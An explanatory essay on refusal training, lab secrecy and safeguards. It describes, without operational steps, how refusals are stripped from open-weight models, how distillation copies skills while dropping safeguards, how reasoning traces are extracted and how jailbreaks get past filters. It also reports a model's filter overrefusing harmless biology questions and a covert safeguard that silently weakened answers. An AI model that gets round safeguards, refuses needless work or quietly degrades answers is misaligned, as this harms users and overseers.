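# Can AI labs keep refusal training proprietary, and would that feed a "dark AI" market?

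## What is refusal training, and which parts of it could a lab keep to itself?

Refusal training teaches an AI model to decline harmful requests while still answering legitimate ones. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, routinely use it. They need it because a model trained on a large part of the internet learns things that could help someone commit a crime.

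A language model is in essence a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces in response to the text it receives. Whoever has the weights can run the model and change it. Developers set the weights in two phases. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous collection of documents, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more likely. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but has no settled way of behaving. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. Post-training, which is all the training that follows, turns this text predictor into an assistant and improves skills such as programming. It also includes refusal training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the same order, with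 pretraining on a "proprietary mix" of web text, other datasets and synthetic data, followed by post-training towards the values in a document that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. It does not aim to erase what the model learned in pretraining, so the model may still have the knowledge it declines to provide. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, treats refusal training separately from data filtering, in which a developer removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. If the data is well filtered, the model has little dangerous knowledge to reveal.

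### From a written policy to a trained refusal

Refusal training begins with a document on what the model should and should not do. OpenAI's public version is the Model Spec, first released in 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* illustrated it with two requests about shoplifting, one from a user who wants tips for getting away with it and one from a small shop owner who asks which common methods to look out for. Under the policy, the model should answer the shopkeeper directly, and replying "I can't help with that" is a mistake. It would also be a mistake to give the first user a list of effective methods. OpenAI accepted that a thief can pose as a shopkeeper. It classed such cases as human misuse, not misbehaviour by the model, and left them to its usage policies, under which it may act against the user's account.

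The next component is a set of example requests with good answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI produced them for GPT-5. Every safety-related request belongs to a category, such as illicit wrongdoing or privacy, and each category has its own rules. The team attached the relevant rules to the request, told a reasoning model (one that writes out its working before it answers) to consult them, and recorded both the working and the answer. A second model judged the answers against the same rules, and the team discarded the unsafe ones. The team then removed the rules from the remaining examples, leaving the request, the working and the answer. A model that trains on these examples has to reproduce the policy's reasoning without seeing the policy, which is how the policy's content gets into the model's weights.

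Suppose the pile includes both shoplifting requests. The shopkeeper's request is paired with a list of things to watch for on the shop floor, and the would-be thief's with a polite refusal, a short reason, and perhaps an offer of help with something lawful.

Supervised fine-tuning puts these examples to use. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of chosen examples, and "supervised" means that each example includes the answer to imitate. For every token of that answer, the training software checks how probable the model thought it was, and adds up a penalty:

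loss = − Σ log p(next token of the good answer | request, answer so far)

The penalty is zero if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and it grows as the probabilities shrink. Reducing it makes the model more likely to write the good answer unaided. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives this formula and describes a typical data mixture of ordinary requests with ordinary answers, plus a small share of toxic requests with refusals. A share of about 5% is often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic requests, according to earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues that the paper cites. Openly toxic requests may well need little refusal data, but the shopkeeper's case is harder.

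*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains that harmful requests contain plenty of harmless wording, and that fine-tuning can link all of it to refusal. If most of the training examples that mention shoplifting end in a refusal, the word alone may come to trigger one, and the model will refuse even a shopkeeper who asks how to prevent it. Researchers call this overrefusal. Adding the shopkeeper's request to the training set helps with shopkeepers, but nobody can list in advance every harmless question that resembles a harmful one.

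Reinforcement learning, the last step, works on answers that the model writes itself. A grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In one common form people do the rating, and Bengio and colleagues warn that their ratings can be inconsistent or systematically wrong. OpenAI's method for GPT-5 uses two automated graders instead. One scores safety (s), meaning how well the answer keeps to the policy, and the other scores helpfulness (h). Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product, r = h × s. Some invented scores for the two shoplifting requests show the effect:

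| Request | Answer | Safety (s) | Helpfulness (h) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | Full list of things to watch for | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shopkeeper | Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Would-be thief | Practical guide to stealing | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Would-be thief | Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Would-be thief | Refusal with a reason and a lawful alternative | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Because the reward is safety multiplied by usefulness, an unsafe answer gets no reward, however useful it is, and a needless refusal gets almost none.

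OpenAI's earlier method, used for its o3 model, rewarded the model for choosing correctly between complying and refusing. Yuan and colleagues call only that method "refusal training" and call their newer one "safe-completion" training, but the first term can describe both, since both teach a model to decline what is harmful and answer what is not. They compared the two by training two versions of one model that differed only in the safety-training method, then testing them on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The newer method produced safer answers on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. The two were about equally safe on openly malicious requests, but the newer method's safe replies scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale where a bare refusal gets 1. OpenAI ran and graded this comparison itself, but it is still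 a fairly clean demonstration that the training method matters as well as the policy behind it.

Developers also use adversarial training, in which they devise requests that get past the model's refusals, then train it to refuse those too. This helps, but developers never catch every such request. In late 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that skilled attackers given ten tries still got past safeguards about half the time.

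### Safeguards around the model

Everything described so far ends up in the model's weights. In *AI Safety Part I*, a Stanford lecture, Stamos goes on from policy, training and testing to the safeguards a company adds when it puts the model into service and to live monitoring of its use. These sit outside the model and include filters on requests and answers, checks on who holds an account, and staff or software that look for patterns of abuse. If the thief poses as a shopkeeper and gets an answer, only this outer layer could catch him.

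One example is the filter described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It consists of classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous biology in users' requests and the model's answers. When a classifier flags something, the system passes the request to a less capable model. The classifier has its own written rules and training data, so building it means repeating the policy and training work on a smaller scale. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter so broad that it blocked almost all biology questions, including harmless ones about lab results and symptoms. Over several weeks, it rewrote the rules with advice from experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. All the work Anthropic describes was on the classifier, and Fable 5 itself could stay unchanged.

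The outer layer can make two products out of one model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and anyone may use it. Mythos is offered through vetted access, which means that organisations must apply and pass a check of who they are and what they want it for. In the system card for the previous pair, Anthropic states that the two models share identical weights. It also mentions a "helpful-only" version, which exists during training and has no safeguards, so Anthropic makes a capable model without refusals as a step towards its finished product.

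### Who can monitor, update or withdraw a model

Filters and account checks have to be run by a company that controls access to the model. A closed model always has such a company, because people can reach the model only through a service that its developer or a licensed partner runs, and the weights stay on company machines. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify.

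The developer of a closed model can log requests and notice a customer who repeatedly asks about the same poison. It can change the model or its filters, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and every user gets the change at once. It can also close an account or take the whole model out of service. The developer of an open-weight model loses these powers over every copy that people download. It cannot see how people use those copies or take them back, and although it can release an improved version, nobody has to install it. Bengio and colleagues weigh this loss of control against real benefits, including wider access and research that others can reproduce.

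An open-weight model usually comes with refusals because they are part of its weights. Someone who downloads the model can remove them, and WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that this has recently become far easier. Many people instead use open-weight models through an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines and sells access to them. The provider can choose whether to add its own filters and account checks.

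### Five things that could be proprietary

To "keep refusal training proprietary" could mean keeping any of five things:

1. The policy, meaning the rules on what to refuse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the public document "an interface, not an implementation" and adds that it does not cover every internal policy distinction. A lab can thus publish its principles and hold back the fine print. The fine print also changes. With GPT-5, OpenAI's test for crime-related requests moved from whether the user wanted advice on wrongdoing to whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to it, which made room for a broad overview of how car thieves work.
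2. The training data: the example requests, the good answers, and the collected attacks that the model has practised refusing.
3. The training method, such as the way of generating and filtering examples or the formula for the reward.
4. The resulting weights, in which the refusals sit together with all the model's other abilities.
5. The outside safeguards: classifiers, account checks and monitoring, along with the rules and data behind them.

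Training data and training methods are separate assets. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three small open-weight models by three methods: plain supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on examples that include the reasoning behind each safety decision, and preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. The method, and not just the data, changed how the models computed a refusal internally. None of the methods achieved all of the researchers' goals: refusals that do not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. A rival who obtained a lab's examples but not its method might therefore produce a model whose refusals work differently internally and perhaps break more easily.

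A developer can also release some of the other items without the rest. Publishing a model's weights releases the fourth item, but the developer can keep the second and third entirely private. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the refusals without learning how the developer produced them. The weights do not include the fifth item.

### The claim

The claim is that labs keep their refusal training secret, as companies do with other valuable know-how, and that developers who lack it release models that refuse little or nothing. These models would attract the users whom guarded models turn away, and sellers would appear to serve them. AI would then divide into a supervised part, where companies apply policies, filters and account checks, and an unregulated market beyond their reach. That market would resemble the dark web, the sites that people can visit only with special anonymising software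 and that lie outside ordinary search engines and supervised platforms. "Dark AI" has become a loose name for models and services without safeguards, often for use in crime.

*The inevitable emergence of black market LLM infrastructure*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar claim. It predicts a "dark web type LLM black market" (LLM stands for large language model) where buyers could find models for hacking, misinformation or deepfake images. It cites the existing illicit trades in weapons, malware and personal data as precedents, and argues that regulation of open-weight models would come too late because people have already downloaded and stored them. However, the models on this market are "specifically stripped of guardrails". Since they had refusal training that was later removed, the labs' secrecy plays no part in how they came about.

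## Can a lab keep its refusal training methods secret?

A lab mostly cannot keep its refusal training methods secret, because labs have already published most of what a competitor would need. A lab with good computer security can keep a closed model's weights secret, but know-how is harder to protect. That know-how includes the policy, the training method, the training data and the safeguards outside the model. Anyone can read the leading labs' policies and the outlines of their methods, while the training data and the exact rules inside the filters mostly remain private.

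### What the labs have published

In December 2022 Anthropic published a training method called Constitutional AI, along with the short list of principles the company had written for it. The method replaced human ratings of harmfulness with a model's judgements. A model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against one of the principles, and rewrote it. Anthropic then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers, a model picked the one that fitted a principle better, and those choices supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

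OpenAI followed in December 2024 with a paper on deliberative alignment, its method for training the o-series of reasoning models. The paper introduced the step of removing the safety rules from the examples before the model learns from them. This step is still part of GPT-5's training. The method needs no human-written answers. A rival with a capable model and a written policy could probably follow the paper without much expense.

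The written policies are public too. In January 2026 Anthropic released the constitution it uses for Claude under CC0, a licence that lets anyone use a text for any purpose without asking. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* also lists the kinds of training data that Claude generates from the document: material that teaches the constitution, conversations where it might matter, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. A competitor could legally adopt the whole text, but it would still lack this data and the narrower guidelines that Anthropic gives its models on matters such as cybersecurity requests and jailbreaks (techniques for getting past safeguards). Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) applies to the general-access models, but the company also has some specialised models that do not fully fit it.

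The labs have been fairly open about the outer layer as well. In early 2025 Anthropic published a paper on constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on examples that a model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the company's tests, the filters cut the success rate of 10,000 attack prompts from 86% to 4.4%. After relaunching Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic listed in detail what the model's cybersecurity filter should stop. The filter should block ransomware and other malware outright, and should also block exploit development and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), at least until the company can better check who is asking. Debugging and patching should pass. Requests to scan public systems often get through, though the filter stops a large share of them as a precaution. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November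 2026, outlines similar layers, from isolated test environments during research to blocking and monitoring after release.

Developers don't have to build their own filters. In 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a free model that labels requests and answers as safe or unsafe. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model anyone can download that classifies content using a written policy the developer supplies. Some attack data is free too. In 2022 Anthropic released nearly 39,000 transcripts of people trying to get harmful answers out of its early models, though attackers have learned a good deal since then. Even so, a lack of published methods is hardly a good reason to release a model without refusals today.

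### What the law protects

A lab that wants to keep the remaining pieces proprietary has three legal tools. The rules differ between countries, and the table summarizes those in the United States.

| Tool | What it protects | How the protection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret | The information becomes generally known, or a rival works it out independently or by reverse engineering |
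| Patent | A new invention, usually for 20 years from filing | The term ends, or a court finds that the invention was not new or was only an abstract idea |
| Contract | Whatever the other party has promised | The copier never agreed to it, hides behind a false identity, or sits beyond the reach of the courts |

Trade secret law works best for unpublished training data and filter rules. A lab can sue an employee who takes the files, but it has no claim against a rival that develops similar examples independently. Once a method has appeared in a paper, the lab cannot make it secret again.

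A patent would not keep a refusal method secret, because the applicant must describe the invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it, and the patent office publishes the description. A patent could stop competitors from using the method, but it would be hard to enforce. Any infringement would happen inside a competitor's data centre, and a refusal looks much the same to a user whichever method produced it.

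It is unclear whether any leading lab holds a patent on refusal training or has ever tried to enforce one. OpenAI has publicly pledged to use its patents only defensively, as long as others do not act against it or its users. The labs have based their complaints about copying on contracts. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all treated Chinese firms' copying of their models as a breach of their terms of service. Those terms are hard to enforce against someone who opened an account under a false name.

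### How methods spread

Researchers who change jobs aren't allowed to take documents, but they will remember which kinds of example worked and which didn't. California, where all three of those companies have their headquarters, voids most agreements that bar an employee from joining a competitor. A group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Methods also spread through informal talk. One former OpenAI employee recalled that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which helps labs in the same city but probably does little for a lab in China.

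Users can sometimes recover a policy by prompting the model. In late 2025 Richard Weiss prompted the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 until it reproduced a long document about its own values. The document was not in the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model at the start of a conversation, so it had to come from training. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* reports that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was real and that the company had used it in training. Anthropic published the full constitution the following January. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times that of the model's published system prompt. A lab that trains a model thoroughly on a text and then sells access to the model runs some risk of exposing the text. Prompting is much less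 likely to recover the reward formula or the filter's rules, because the model may never have seen them in writing.

Competitors can also work methods out for themselves, usually by building on published research. A few months after OpenAI published a paper on deliberative alignment without its training data, a largely academic team built STAR-1, a public set of 1,000 examples in which a model reasons through safety rules before it answers. The team used it to fine-tune open-weight reasoning models and reported that safety improved by an average of 40% across four benchmarks, while reasoning ability fell by about 1%.

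### Why distillation can leave the refusals behind

Labs routinely use distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading labs set up, describes it as an efficient transfer of knowledge from a "teacher" model to a "student". The labs worry about unauthorised distillation by competitors, because a student can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards.

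A developer can copy a closed model's skills without its refusals because the student model learns only from the examples it gets. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, points out that the developer can target particular skills through its choice of prompts. Suppose it sends the closed model a million programming requests. Nearly all the replies contain code and hardly any contain a refusal. Fine-tuning then trains the student to predict the code, and nothing in the data teaches it to turn down a request for help with a poison. The developer can delete any refusals that do appear. The original lab's filters and account checks aren't copied either, since they stay on the lab's machines.

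The reported campaigns fit this description. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, aimed at programming and the use of software tools. DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000. Some of its requests had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which supplies a reward signal for training another model by reinforcement learning. Others asked for inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic thinks was probably meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer away from censored topics. So distillation can transfer a habit of avoiding certain subjects when the copier wants one, though DeepSeek seems to have wanted a different habit from Claude's.

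In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that models built this way are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". By October, its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) stated that companies had released such models "without proportionally robust safeguards". The Frontier Model Forum warns only that copying a model may not preserve its safety measures. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI backed the charge of copying itself, alleging that six named Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

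The American labs have a commercial interest in this argument, and Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, cautions that nobody knows exactly how much ability distillation transfers. The mechanism is sound, but a distilled model need not lack refusals. Its developer can add refusal training afterwards using the published methods, if it is willing to do so and to bear the cost. So if distilled models have weak safeguards, the American labs' secrecy about refusals is not the reason.

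Labs now guard their models' reasoning more closely than before. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in July 2026, whose operators got models to reproduce reasoning that OpenAI withholds from users. They did this without breaking encryption or entering a database. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from that November, presents protecting this reasoning as a safety matter. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found student models trained on the exact reasoning outperformed those trained on summaries of it. In one internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic estimates that its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by around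 90 to 99%.

These measures probably protect some of the refusal method too. If a model has learned to reason through safety rules, its reasoning will show how it applies them, and a competitor could train on that. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it, since it often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

### What a newcomer can copy easily, and what it cannot

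Training a model in basic refusal takes very little data. In 2023 a team led by researchers at Meta fine-tuned a model, LIMA, on 1,000 examples, 13 of which involved toxic or malicious requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. Bianchi and colleagues also found that a small share of refusals in the training mixture is often enough. Any developer who can fine-tune a model can do this.

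LIMA's low-cost approach also has limits. Ten of the 30 prompts had clearly malicious intent, and the model handled only six of those safely. Copying refusals from a better model may not close the gap. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried to make three open-weight models resist jailbreaks in many languages by training them on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. The models became less safe. At least two of the three were finished assistants that had already learned to refuse, and the copied examples may have disrupted that behavior. The result is therefore weaker evidence about models that haven't learned to refuse. Still, it suggests that good refusals from a strong model can't replace the training that produced them.

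The hard part is calibration, which means deciding exactly which requests to answer and which to decline. When Fable 5 came out, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" set off the model's filter. Anthropic had all the data and methods it could want, but it did not have a precise filter ready. Biology has many borderline cases. As Anthropic points out, the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom, and a filter that blocks everything about toxins would have blocked that work. The revised filter of August 2026 still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

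A lab also needs a steady supply of new attacks to train against. Some come from its own staff and some from outsiders it pays to find weaknesses. Anthropic ran such bounties against its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026. It then tested an automated attacker it had built on the same eight questions and three generations of filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch by moving people from other teams.

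Little of a lab's advantage in refusal training depends on secrecy. A competitor could know exactly how Anthropic builds a filter and still lack the biologists, the bounty programme and the millions of real conversations that show where the filter goes wrong. A small developer without these resources will tend to produce a model that refuses too much or too little, and customers are quicker to complain about excessive refusals.

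### What is known about withholding

Labs hold back some safety research. The term "safety hoarding", meaning withholding important safety research for commercial reasons, comes from a 2025 forum post. Its writer searched for the labs' publication policies and asked a few current and former employees about them. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said the company had become less open over several years, with more hurdles before publication. Another former employee said the team working on the control of very advanced AI, which OpenAI has since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish. Two Anthropic researchers were more positive. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, though it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that staff were generally free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the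 effort of writing it.

The post's account of Google DeepMind drew on an April 2025 Financial Times report. The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Former staff told the newspaper that the company had grown wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad.

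This evidence is thin, as the post's writer admitted. The writer was confident that labs keep some safety work internal but much less confident about why, and thought it was mostly because papers take time to write and many results are too small to merit one. Nobody outside the labs can count the papers that never appeared. None of the interviews describes a lab withholding a better way to train refusals. The reported embargo covered strategically important work on generative AI, which might or might not include such a method. The interviews and the newspaper report do support the claim that labs publish research more slowly and selectively than they did in 2022.

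### Does secrecy make safeguards stronger?

Labs can reasonably withhold some details because they help attackers. Someone who knows what a filter looks for can try to phrase a request so that the filter misses it. Even the forum post on hoarding made an exception for jailbreaks and weaknesses in safeguards. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity applies the same idea. One of its four scores measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, and Anthropic gives the highest score to a jailbreak that is already public and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

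Security engineers have long distrusted this sort of reasoning. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Methods eventually leak, and a defence that fails when they do is weak. If a key leaks, its owner can change it in minutes.

Refusal training fits the principle only in part, because it has no key. A model's refusals have weak spots whether or not the lab publishes its training method, and attackers find them by trial and error on the live service. Three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. Anthropic responded with a new filter that blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless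 programming requests. The company says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Keeping an open weakness secret still gives a lab time to fix it. The closest equivalent to a key is the current version of the filter, which a lab can retrain and replace.

A lab has good reason to keep unrepaired jailbreaks and the inner workings of its current filters secret. It has much less reason to hide its training method, since knowing that OpenAI multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score would barely help a would-be poisoner. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page promises regular reports on the methods that malicious users try, which suggests that the company doesn't rely on obscurity.

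A lab can also share details privately instead of publishing them. Cybersecurity companies commonly publish general advice but exchange sensitive details in closed groups. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a similar arrangement with the American and British government bodies that test AI models. Anthropic gave their testers prototypes of its safeguards before launch, along with versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on a less protected version and refine it against more protected ones, which helped them find subtler weaknesses. A lab that showed its safeguards to nobody would have to find such weaknesses itself before criminals did.

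Anthropic has also tried hiding a safeguard from its own users. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with visible filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Another safeguard weakened its answers to requests for help with building advanced AI models, without telling the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* notes that the launch announcement didn't mention this safeguard. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that it appeared only in the 319-page system card. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

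Researchers found the passage within hours and were furious, including some who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly. By the next evening Anthropic had apologised and agreed to make the safeguard visible. In its statement, which *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces, the company acknowledged that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so the filter would have to stop more harmless requests until the company could improve it. The secrecy had some value, because an attacker who cannot tell when a filter has acted cannot easily learn to avoid it, and the filter can be narrower. But honest customers could not tell either, so they had no way of knowing which answers to trust.

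## Does a lab gain by sharing its safeguards or by withholding them?

Whether a lab gains by sharing a safeguard depends mostly on what the safeguard does for customers. A lab tends to gain by sharing a method that prevents rare disasters, because a disaster at one lab hurts the whole industry. If a method makes the lab's own model more pleasant to use, the lab tends to gain by withholding it, because the method wins customers from rivals. Refusal training has both effects, so a lab has a reason to share it and a reason to withhold it.

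### Why a company might give safety research away

One simple economic argument is that labs will share safety research but keep capabilities research (on what a model can do) private, because customers react differently to the two kinds of failure. Suppose ChatGPT can't fix a bug in a customer's program and Claude can. Anthropic can show the customer the working program, and the customer switches. Now suppose ChatGPT tries to blackmail a customer. Anthropic can't easily show that Claude is safer, because such failures are rare and a few well-behaved conversations prove little. The customer may give up on AI, and Anthropic then loses a sale because of its competitor's mistake. Economists call this a spillover, a gain or loss that one company's action causes for others.

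Safety failures are also harder to recover from. If a model fails to fix a customer's bug, the customer can try another model a minute later. In the extreme case, if an AI system caused human extinction, no customer or lab could recover.

If this argument is right, a lab gains financially when its rivals are safer, so it should be willing to share what it knows about safety. But it would also tend to underinvest in safety research, because it pays the whole cost and much of the benefit goes to its competitors.

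One objection is that customers experience good refusals as a capability. Someone with a legitimate question doesn't care whether the model can't answer it or won't. Differences in what models refuse are also easy to demonstrate. When Fable 5's filter reacted to "What is protein?", any competitor could have asked its own model the same question and published the answer. A lab whose model judges borderline requests well therefore has a selling point and a reason to keep its method secret. Defenders of the argument reply that refusals are no longer the main use of safety research, much of which now concerns models that act for long periods without supervision.

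That reply supports the argument about safety research in general, but it doesn't answer the objection about refusal training. A lab can't easily share the part that prevents disasters and keep the part that customers notice to itself, because the two are hard to separate. Anthropic's retraining of Fable 5's biology filter, for example, had to both let through harmless questions about symptoms and keep blocking help with weapons.

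### A worked example

In this example with invented figures, five labs sell similar models, and one of them could develop a refusal method that cuts a lab's chance of a serious incident from 10% to 4%. An incident costs the lab responsible $200 million and each of the other four $50 million in lost trust.

The inventor saves an average of $12 million (0.06 × $200 million) by using the method. If it also gives the method to its four rivals, each of them becomes six percentage points less likely to have an incident that would cost the inventor $50 million. This saves the inventor another $12 million on average (4 × 0.06 × $50 million).

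Sharing has a price, because the inventor gives up the extra sales that a better model would have brought it. In general, a lab that cares only about money shares when

(n − 1) × Δp × c > S

where n is the number of labs, Δp is the fall in the chance of an incident, c is what a rival's incident costs the inventor, and S is the sales advantage that it loses by sharing. The table works this out for two values of S.

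| | Sales advantage of $8 million | Sales advantage of $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Inventor's gain if it shares | 12 + 12 = $24 million | 12 + 12 = $24 million |
| Inventor's gain if it withholds | 12 + 8 = $20 million | 12 + 20 = $32 million |
| Better choice | Share | Withhold |
| Worth developing for $30 million? | No | Yes, but only to keep |

An incident costs the whole industry 200 + 4 × 50 = $400 million. If all five labs used the method, they would together save 5 × 0.06 × 400 = $120 million, four times the $30 million it costs to develop. But if the sales advantage is below $12 million, the inventor can gain at most $24 million, so it won't develop the method. With a sales advantage of $20 million, it develops the method and keeps it to itself. The five labs together then save only $24 million on incidents, less than the method cost, but the inventor still comes out ahead because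 it takes sales from the others.

The decision to share depends on the $50 million spillover. If customers could reliably tell a safe lab from an unsafe one, the spillover would shrink. It might even become a gain for the inventor, as frightened customers switched to it, and then sharing would never be profitable. With a sales advantage of $20 million, the spillover would have to exceed about $83 million before the inventor shared.

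The failure to invest has a different cause: the inventor can't collect from the others who benefit. Each rival would save $12 million on its own incidents by adopting the method, so it could afford a licence. Four licences at $3 million each would raise the inventor's gain from sharing to $36 million, enough to pay for the research. The five labs could also split the research cost at $6 million each, and each would gain $24 million.

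The example assumes that every lab wants its models to refuse. A developer that sets out to sell a model without refusals wouldn't use the method even if it were free, so sharing it could do only a limited amount about the illicit market. The figures also omit harm to the public. If an incident did $1 billion of such harm, the method would be worth far more to society than $120 million, but that extra value wouldn't appear in any lab's accounts.

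### Five conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all then worked at OpenAI, expected AI companies to underinvest in safety for several reasons, including harm to outsiders. In most industries, they argued, customers, courts and regulators push companies to make safe products. These pressures are weaker in AI because buyers can't judge how safe a complex system is, regulators struggle to, and the damage from a large accident could exceed what a company could pay.

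Competition makes this worse. A lab that cuts its safety work can release a product sooner, and its rivals then cut theirs to keep up. The labs can end up ranked roughly as they would have been anyway, but with riskier products. Askell and colleagues concede that this depends on whether being first brings a real advantage, which it doesn't in some industries. Drug companies also race to market without a comparable drop in safety, most plausibly because regulation and liability make dangerous shortcuts expensive.

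The paper treats the problem as a game between two companies. Each can cooperate, by keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, or defect. A company cooperates when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here p is the probability it assigns to the other's cooperation. The letters a to d are its payoffs when both cooperate (a), when it cooperates alone (b), when only the other does (c), and when neither does (d). Five conditions make cooperation more likely. The same reasoning fits two labs that are deciding whether to exchange refusal methods:

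| Condition | In the formula | For two labs exchanging refusal methods |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p is high | Each expects the other to send something useful back |
| Shared upside | a is high | Both gain a lot when both models are harder to misuse |
| Low exposure | b is not very low | A lab that shares and gets nothing back loses little |
| Low advantage | c is low | A lab that takes without giving gains little |
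| Shared downside | d is low | Both expect to suffer if both withhold |

Trust alone may not be enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that receiving the other lab's method is worth $12 million and giving one away costs $8 million. If both labs share, each gains $4 million (a). A lab that shares alone loses $8 million (b), a lab that only takes gains $12 million (c), and if neither shares, nothing changes (d = 0). Withholding is then always $8 million better, even for a lab that is certain the other will share.

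Repeated dealings can change this. If a lab that takes without giving is shut out of later exchanges worth $10 million, c falls to $2 million, and sharing pays once a lab is more than 80% confident in the other. If the labs also hand over their methods in stages, so that a lab that gets nothing back has lost only $3 million, that threshold falls to 60%. Askell and colleagues recommend opening up gradually for much the same reason. They also suggest joint research, common benchmarks and shared datasets for safety work, which would spread both the cost and the results.

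### What openness does to a race

Bostrom (2016) argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that the effects of openness depend on what a developer shares. If developers publish their source code and scientific ideas, their competitors catch up, and a leader with a narrow lead can't slow down without risking it. For example, a team that spends an extra six months making a completed system controllable may lose its lead to a less careful team. Any safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable carries the same risk.

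Bostrom, however, writes that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. One reason is that developers get constant feedback on what a system can do but much less on whether it is safe, so they can fool themselves more easily about its safety than about its ability. Outsiders can correct for that. Bostrom was writing mainly about whether systems far more advanced than the chatbots of 2016 would do what their designers intended, but the argument about outside scrutiny still applies well to refusals, which outsiders keep finding ways around.

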